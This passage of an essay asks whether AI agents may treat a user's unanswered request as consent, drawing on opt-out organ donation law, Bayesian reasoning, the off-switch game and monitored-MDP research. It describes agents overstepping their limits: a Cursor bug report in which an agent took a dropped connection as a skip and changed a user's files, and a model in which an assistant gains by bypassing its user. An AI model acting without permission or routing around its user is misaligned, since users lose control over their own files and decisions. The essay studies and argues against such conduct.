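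Critics can answer that people have a right to be left alone but no right to have their organs used. Hospitals do not wrong willing donors by turning them down for medical reasons, but taking the kidneys of a man who wanted his body buried whole does seem to wrong him. Gill could say that this intuition comes from how we treat the living and does not apply after death. Even people who agree with him about donors would have no reason to extend the argument to patients who will wake up tomorrow.

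### A duty to donate, or tacit consent

Ben Saunders argued in "Normative Consent and Opt-Out Organ Donation" (2010) that searching for the dead person's wishes was unnecessary. He drew on the political philosopher David Estlund's idea that if it would be wrong for someone to refuse consent, her refusal has no moral force, and others may treat her as though she had consented. On his view, if people have a duty to donate their organs, hospitals can take the organs without actual consent, so it makes no difference whether 30 or 50 of the 56 silent people are willing.

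But a duty to give doesn't usually entitle someone else to take. A rich man may have a duty to support famine relief, yet a charity that empties his bank account is stealing from him. If a refusal has no force, as Saunders's argument implies, it is also hard to see why a hospital must honour one recorded on the opt-out register. He can say that a decent society makes room for people with strong objections, but then the register is a concession to them and no longer depends on consent.

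In "Tacitly Consenting to Donate One's Organs" (2011), Govert den Hartogh argued that failing to register an objection can be actual consent if people know what their silence means and can object without unreasonable burden. Simmons set similar conditions for the silent directors in his boardroom example. Den Hartogh's defence does not depend on polls, because a man who understands the rule and knowingly leaves his name off the register has consented, even if he is not enthusiastic about donating.

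Many people who stay silent do not understand the rule. McLaughlin and Mays report that the English public still doesn't, four years after the law took effect. Under the Welsh code, a family's statement that the patient never knew deemed consent applied to her is not enough alone to show that she did not want to donate. The code exempts a woman who was unable to understand the rule, but not one who was able to understand it and never heard of it. On den Hartogh's conditions, neither woman has consented.

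The Dutch policy comes closer to tacit consent because the government approached each adult individually. But the government still can't tell whether someone who didn't reply read the letter and was content or threw it away unopened. A court faced the same problem with the ticked box on the lottery website.

### How an agent's user differs from a donor

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a photographer's files asks whether it may delete 4,000 old pictures to free some space, and she doesn't reply. A developer couldn't justify the deletion by pointing out that several democracies treat silence as consent to organ donation, a much more serious matter, because the photographer's case lacks almost every feature that makes those laws defensible.

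Those opt-out laws came out of public debate. The Welsh assembly passed its act in 2013, but the act took effect only in December 2015, after a publicity campaign. In most agent software, a few engineers set the timeout rule. Announcing the rule in a changelog would not be enough to remove this difference, but a company could do so by consulting its users and giving them months of warning.

A donor also has her whole adult life in which to object, and she only has to do it once, by making an entry on a register. The photographer has perhaps ten minutes, and tomorrow the agent will have a different question. She could keep a list of things the agent must never do without a reply. The list would be well worth having, but it would protect her only against requests she had thought of in advance, whereas everyone who objects to donation knows exactly what to refuse.

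In all three countries, staff normally speak to the patient's family or someone else who knew her before they act on her silence, and in England they should stop if they can't find anyone. The photographer's AI agent usually has nobody to consult. A second AI model can check whether the deletion looks dangerous, but it has no memory of her, whereas a business partner might remember her saying that she wanted those pictures for an exhibition. If developers followed the example of the English code, an agent that couldn't reach the user or anyone who knows her wishes would leave the files alone.

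The benefits differ in size and in who receives them. *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* reports a suggestion that an opt-out system could save 700 lives a year in England. The people on the waiting list cannot save themselves, so Saunders can argue that others have a duty to help them. Clearing the photographer's disk mostly benefits the photographer, who is the best judge of whether she wants that.

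Organ donation differs from the agent's case mainly because the donor is dead. Nobody can ask her again, and her organs will soon be useless, so the hospital has to act on one presumption or the other. Cohen's argument compares two mistakes because the hospital has only two options, but the agent can also wait. Waiting saves the photographer's pictures if she would have said no, and if she would have said yes, it only leaves her with a full disk for a few hours until she can say so in the morning. Gill's argument that the two mistakes are equal doesn't apply to the agent either, because he made it only about people who can no longer decide anything.

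Some uses of AI agents come closer to the donation laws. Imagine a university whose shared storage is full. It considers having an agent clear out folders that nobody has opened for five years, which would free up space for everyone. Staff would get a term's notice and could protect a folder with one click, and the agent would check each list with the head of department. This plan has most of the features of the donation laws that other uses of agents lack, and a lecturer who read the notice and did nothing would have little to complain about. But a lecturer on sick leave would not have seen the notice. The university can protect her by moving old folders to cheap storage for a year before deleting them, whereas a surgeon cannot put organs back.

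## What an unanswered request tells an AI agent, and when to act on it

Polls and donor registers show what silent people want on average, but an agent needs to know what a particular user wants at a particular moment. Her silence is some evidence of that, and its strength depends on whether she has seen the question and how she usually behaves when she agrees or objects.

### Silence under Bayes' rule

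Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising the probability of a claim after new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, the probability stays the same.

Suppose an agent edits a podcast for a woman who works alone. It asks whether it may cut the long introduction to her next episode, and she hasn't replied by the deadline. Before asking, the agent estimated a 90% chance that she would approve, based on her answers to similar questions. If she sees the question, the chance that she replies in time is 95% if she objects but only 50% if she approves.

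Suppose the agent asks 10,000 questions like this and she sees 95% of them before the deadline. She would approve 9,000. She sees 8,550 of those and leaves half unanswered, which is 4,275, and she misses the other 450, so 4,725 end in silence. She would oppose the remaining 1,000. She sees 950 of those but fails to object in time to about 48, and she misses the other 50, so about 98 end in silence. So when the agent hears nothing, the chance that she would approve is 4,725 in about 4,823, or 98%.

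The table changes two of the assumptions, and its last column gives the chance that she has seen the question at all.

| Chance that she sees the question in time | If she sees it and approves | Chance that she approves, given silence | Chance that she has seen it, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | She replies half the time | 98% | 90% |
| 20% | She replies half the time | 91% | 10% |
| 0% | She cannot reply | 90% | 0% |
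| 95% | She always replies | 82% | 9% |

If the person an agent asks for approval is asleep, the agent knows no more than it did before it asked. If she always writes "fine" when she approves, her silence is slight evidence that she disapproves, though it most likely means she is away.

A short deadline also makes silence weaker evidence of approval. Suppose the agent allows 60 seconds, and in that time she manages to send only 30% of her objections and 10% of her approvals. Even if she sees 95% of the questions, silence raises the chance that she approves only from 90% to 92%, because she probably wouldn't reply within a minute whether she approved or objected.

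These inputs are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them from its records. The starting figure should come from past answers to the same kind of question. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they answer, so for a plan the agent might start with a 61% chance of approval. Silence would raise that to 89% if the user sees 95% of questions, but to only 63% if the user sees 20%.

### What people mean when they give no feedback

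*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) classifies 227 online sessions in which people trained software, according to when the trainer gave explicit feedback. In 125 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, so silence meant "wrong". In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. The trainer punished mistakes and ignored correct actions, which would make silence mean "right", in only six sessions. In the other three, the trainer rarely responded at all.

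Loftin and colleagues also modeled how likely silence is under each habit. The trainer first judges whether an action was correct, sometimes mistakenly, and then decides whether to respond. If she misjudges one action in ten, and stays silent after 10% of the actions she thinks correct and 90% of those she thinks wrong, she will be silent after 18% of correct actions and 82% of wrong ones. Her silence is then evidence that the action was wrong. If the 10% and 90% were swapped, it would be equally strong evidence that the action was correct.

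A program can work out what a person's silence means from how that person has responded before. In an experiment described by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, amateur dog trainers taught an animated dog to chase rats from a cornfield. One version of the software assumed that its trainer responded equally often to right and wrong moves, so it learned nothing from silence. The other checked how the trainer had responded to moves it already knew to be right or wrong, and used that pattern to interpret the trainer's silences. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the first version.

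The podcaster's agent could similarly check how often she had answered questions about actions she later turned out to be happy with. But it should not use the trainers' figures, because they were commenting on moves the dog had already made, in a game they had sat down to play, and a wrong move by an animated dog put no files at risk. The study is good evidence that habits differ, and that many users may mean "no" by silence when a developer assumes they mean "yes".

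### How large a loss the odds can justify

Even a reliable 98% doesn't settle whether the agent should act. That also depends on what she gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong. If *p* is the chance that she approves, acting now beats waiting for her only when

*p* × (gain from not waiting) > (1 − *p*) × (loss if she did not want it).

At 98%, the loss can be about 48 times the gain before waiting is better. At 91%, it can be ten times the gain, at 90% nine times, and at 82% less than five times.

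Cutting the introduction is an easy case. The agent makes the cut in a copy, so if she wanted to keep the introduction, she can restore it in two minutes. If she is happy with the cut, she has a finished episode an hour sooner. The loss is a thirtieth of the gain, so under the rule the agent should go ahead even if the chance of approval were 4%.

Suppose the agent also asks whether it may delete the raw interview recordings to free some disk space. Deleting them tonight would save her £5 in storage charges. If she still needs them, repeating the interviews would cost £2,000, and some of the guests might refuse. Even if the agent were 98% sure she no longer needs them, deleting them would save £4.90 on average but lose £40. The agent would need to be more than 99.75% sure for the expected saving to exceed the expected loss.

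Her silence could not make the agent that sure. Even if she always objected when she saw a question and disagreed, there would still be a 5% chance that she had missed this one, which limits the odds to about 95 to one. Understanding her habits better would not raise that limit. The agent can do more by reducing the harm a mistake would do. If it moves the recordings to a cheap external drive instead of deleting them, she loses only a few minutes if it is wrong.

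The rule is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because a small error in a high probability greatly changes the tolerable loss. If the true chance is 96% rather than 98%, the tolerable loss roughly halves, to 24 times the gain. The agent also has to estimate the loss, and it may not know facts that affect it, such as that one of the guests has since died.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a simple model to show why a machine that is unsure what a person wants should let her stop it. A robot is considering an action and wants to do what is best for its human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either switch it off or let it proceed.

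Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (9 minus 5), and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she knows what the action is worth and chooses sensibly, she will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 9 on average. The robot does better by waiting even though it is fairly confident, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

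In this game the robot can learn from not being switched off. If the human lets it continue, the robot can infer that the action is good for her. This inference works only because, in the model, she is at the switch and knows what the robot plans to do and what it is worth to her, so it doesn't support reading silence as approval in general.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a switch that turns the robot off at random. The robot then learns nothing by waiting, so it never does better by waiting than by choosing the best option on its own. The case is similar when the user is away and nobody can press the switch. A robot that announces its plan, waits and goes ahead gets an average of 4, the same as if it had never asked. If it holds the action until the user returns, it gets 9 minus the loss from the delay, so it should hold unless that loss is more than 5.

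People who are present can also choose badly. One example in the paper is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. When the robot's belief about the action's worth follows a normal curve, its incentive to wait is

(variance of its belief) × (how strongly her choice responds to the action's worth) − (size of its average estimate) × (chance that she overrules it).

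The robot therefore has more reason to wait when it is unsure and when the human chooses well, and less when she overrules it at random. *The Off-Switch Game* adds that designers can't just make a robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty about her preferences will not keep deferring to her.

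A confident agent has an argument against asking a careless user, since most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. But the same carelessness means the agent can't rely on her silence, just as a self-driving car can't judge its driving by whether a toddler leaves the off switch alone.

### When the human knows too little

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

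| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files stay where they are) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code gives −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gives +2. The average result over the four combinations is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, so the assistant has a reason to bypass the user even when she decides sensibly.

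The user's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. When she lets the code run on version 2.0, the assistant learns which version she has, but she hasn't judged whether the code suits that version. Similarly, a podcaster might not object to "Delete unused media?" because she doesn't know that the agent counts her interviews as unused. She hasn't judged whether the interviews should be deleted.

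The best remedy in this example is to include the missing fact in the question. If the assistant could say "this code is for version 1.0", she would allow only the two matching combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But they also found cases in which a little communication, or a better-informed human, made it best for the AI to defer less often.

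The model assumes a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking questions. It also scores only results, so an assistant that runs code without permission loses no points for it.

### Learning when nobody is watching

Reinforcement learning trains software with numerical rewards, and it normally assumes that the software sees a reward after every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when it doesn't. One example is a household robot that gets feedback from its owner. If the robot spills water while she is out, it gets no complaint, and the floor may be dry before she comes home. The spill was still bad, and the robot should not conclude that she doesn't mind.

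Parisi and colleagues' model separates the value of an action, which is the same whether or not the owner is at home, from the monitor, the process that determines whether the robot sees that value. Ordinary training combines the two. When the robot can't see the value, it receives a symbol for "not observed" instead of a number. They warn against replacing that symbol with an arbitrary value, which is what a timeout rule does when it records "yes" or "skipped" because nobody has replied.

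Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested three ways of handling missing feedback on a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot could ask for feedback at a small penalty. A version that treated missing feedback as zero never stopped asking. Another discarded the cases where feedback was missing and kept asking whenever it watered something. A third predicted the missing feedback from the feedback it had seen, and soon learned to water the plants properly without asking.

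The third method failed when conditions changed. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti, which the robot should not water, only in the half of the room where it got no feedback. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although they looked different to it. An agent that has learned from a hundred approved edits that its user likes a tidy project could make the same mistake by deleting her backups.

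In a later test, the researchers reduced the problem by making the robot more cautious. They trained many prediction models and chose the robot's behaviour by how well it would do under the worst of ten. The robot then watered some kinds of unfamiliar plants in the unwatched half about a fifth as often as before, and it kept watering the familiar ones. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this approach. When a program can never observe some rewards, assuming the worst about them lets it guarantee the best possible worst-case result.

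An optimistic program may also never find out that it is wrong. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. The program must give up some reward to press a button before it can see what either coin is worth. If it assumes the best about both, it takes the near coin every time and never presses the button to learn about the far one. Similarly, an agent that assumes its user approves whenever she is silent, and counts each question only as a delay, will not discover which of its habits she dislikes.

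All these experiments used small simulated worlds, and nobody in them could withhold permission.

### A dropped connection that looked like an answer

In Cursor, a dropped connection could also produce the message that the user had skipped a question. In *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a user running a version from April 2026 reported that the agent sometimes received this message when he hadn't skipped anything. Once, it arrived after 44 seconds, while four questions were still on his screen.

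He then ran eight tests over about 15 hours. All eight ended in the same message, after delays ranging from 18 minutes to more than three hours. Neither the length of the question nor whether he was using the computer explained the differences. In at least one case, the message reached the agent while he was typing his answers, which were lost.

Cursor's staff traced the problem to connections that could drop after being idle for a long time. A dropped connection left the question with an empty result, which the program translated into the sentence about skipping, so the agent could not tell it from a real decision to skip. Another user put his computer to sleep with a question open. When he woke it, the question was still waiting on the screen, but the agent had noted that he had skipped it, proceeded with default choices and finished changing his files.

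A failed reply channel is worse than an ordinary missed message because the user may have seen the question and be typing "no." If her reply can't arrive, the agent will hear nothing whether she approves or objects, so by Bayes' rule her silence isn't evidence of either. However attentive she is, her silence is no more informative than a sleeping user's. Before an agent draws any conclusion from silence, it needs evidence that an objection would have reached it.

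A developer can supply some of that evidence. The program can check that the connection stayed open, confirm that the question appeared on the screen, and report a lost connection as such. If the user answered another question five minutes after this one appeared, her replies were getting through then. Activity elsewhere on the computer is weaker evidence, because she may be working in another window.

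The user who reported the bug found a workaround. He told his agents to note the time before and after each question, to ignore any message about skipping, and to ask again in plain text and end their turn. The agent could then do nothing until he wrote back. Cursor later changed the program itself. From version 3.10 the question stays open when the connection drops, and the agent goes on waiting. The company did not add the separate message for timeouts that he had asked for, because it had removed the situation in which a skip could appear without a user. (The complaints about lost answers in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* concern the earlier version 3.7.)

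### What to do while waiting

An agent that should not act yet can still be useful. Suppose it is eleven at night, the podcaster hasn't answered the question about her recordings, and the episode is due out at seven.

The agent can carry on with work that doesn't depend on her answer, or that she can easily undo. For example, it can clean up the sound and shorten the introduction in a copy. But many small edits can be hard to undo together even if each one is easy to undo, so the agent should save the whole project as it was when the agent asked the question. If the disk is nearly full, it should stop before the copies use up the space she needs for recording in the morning.

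It can also prepare the next step without taking it. For the deletion, it can list the recordings with their dates and sizes and mark the ones she has never used in an episode, so she can decide quickly when she wakes. For the episode, it can export one version with the introduction and one without. This reduces what she loses by the delay, which weakens the case for acting without her. The preparation has to stay private, though. Scheduling an email for six in the morning counts as sending it, because it will go out unless she stops it.

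A second channel may reach her when the first has not. If she has a 20% chance of seeing the question on her computer and, independently, an 80% chance of seeing a text message, the chance that she sees at least one is 84%. If she still doesn't answer, the chance that she approves would be 96%, compared with 91% before the text. The main benefit of the text, though, is that she may well answer it. But channels often fail together. Someone who is asleep misses both messages, so the second adds nothing. The agent should use only channels she has offered for this purpose, and it should put the facts she needs in the message. "Can I delete 80 hours of interviews, with no other copy?" is a better text than "You have a pending request." Saving £5 on storage is not a good reason to ring her at eleven at night.

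Some requests have a deadline. Suppose her hosting company offers a year's service at half price, £60 instead of £120, until midnight. If she hasn't answered by then and has never given the agent permission to buy such things, it should let the offer go. She may lose £60, but that loss is limited and predictable, and she keeps control of her card. The agent should then close the question and tell her what happened, so that she doesn't answer the next morning and think she has bought the plan. If cancelling would itself change something, such as by giving up a booking she already holds, the agent should leave the booking as it is.

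### Why a high probability of approval is not permission

The strongest objection to these calculations is that a correct guess about someone's wishes is still not permission. If the podcaster sees 95% of questions and doesn't answer one, there is a 98% chance that she approves, but only an 89% chance that she has read the question and approves. The other nine points are cases where she hasn't read it but would say yes if she had. If she sees only 20% of questions, the chance that she approves is still 91%, but the chance that she has read the question and approves is 10%, so an agent that relies on the 91% is acting almost entirely on a prediction. Even on the mental view of consent, someone who has never heard of a deletion has not consented to it.

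Someone who favours the calculation could reply that results matter more than the history behind them. If the agent is right 98 times in 100 and the two mistakes do little harm, its users will be better off overall, and most would prefer it to an agent that stops all the time. That is a good argument for shortening an introduction in a copy. But she already permitted that sort of edit when she gave the agent the episode to edit, so the agent doesn't need to treat a probability as permission. The argument is much less persuasive when she has permitted nothing of the kind, because the harm would fall on the few who object, like the five reluctant owners in the bicycle example.

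The calculation is more useful for deciding when to wait. An agent should first check whether it has permission from her instruction, an earlier arrangement or, rarely, an emergency. If it doesn't, it should not act, whatever the value of *p*. If it does, the stakes rule can still show that it should wait. Suppose the podcaster once told the agent to delete old recordings whenever the disk was nearly full. The agent then has permission to delete the interviews tonight, but it has just noticed that one is the only copy of a conversation with a guest who has since died. She may not have had such a recording in mind when she gave the instruction, and waiting until morning costs her £5, so the agent should wait.
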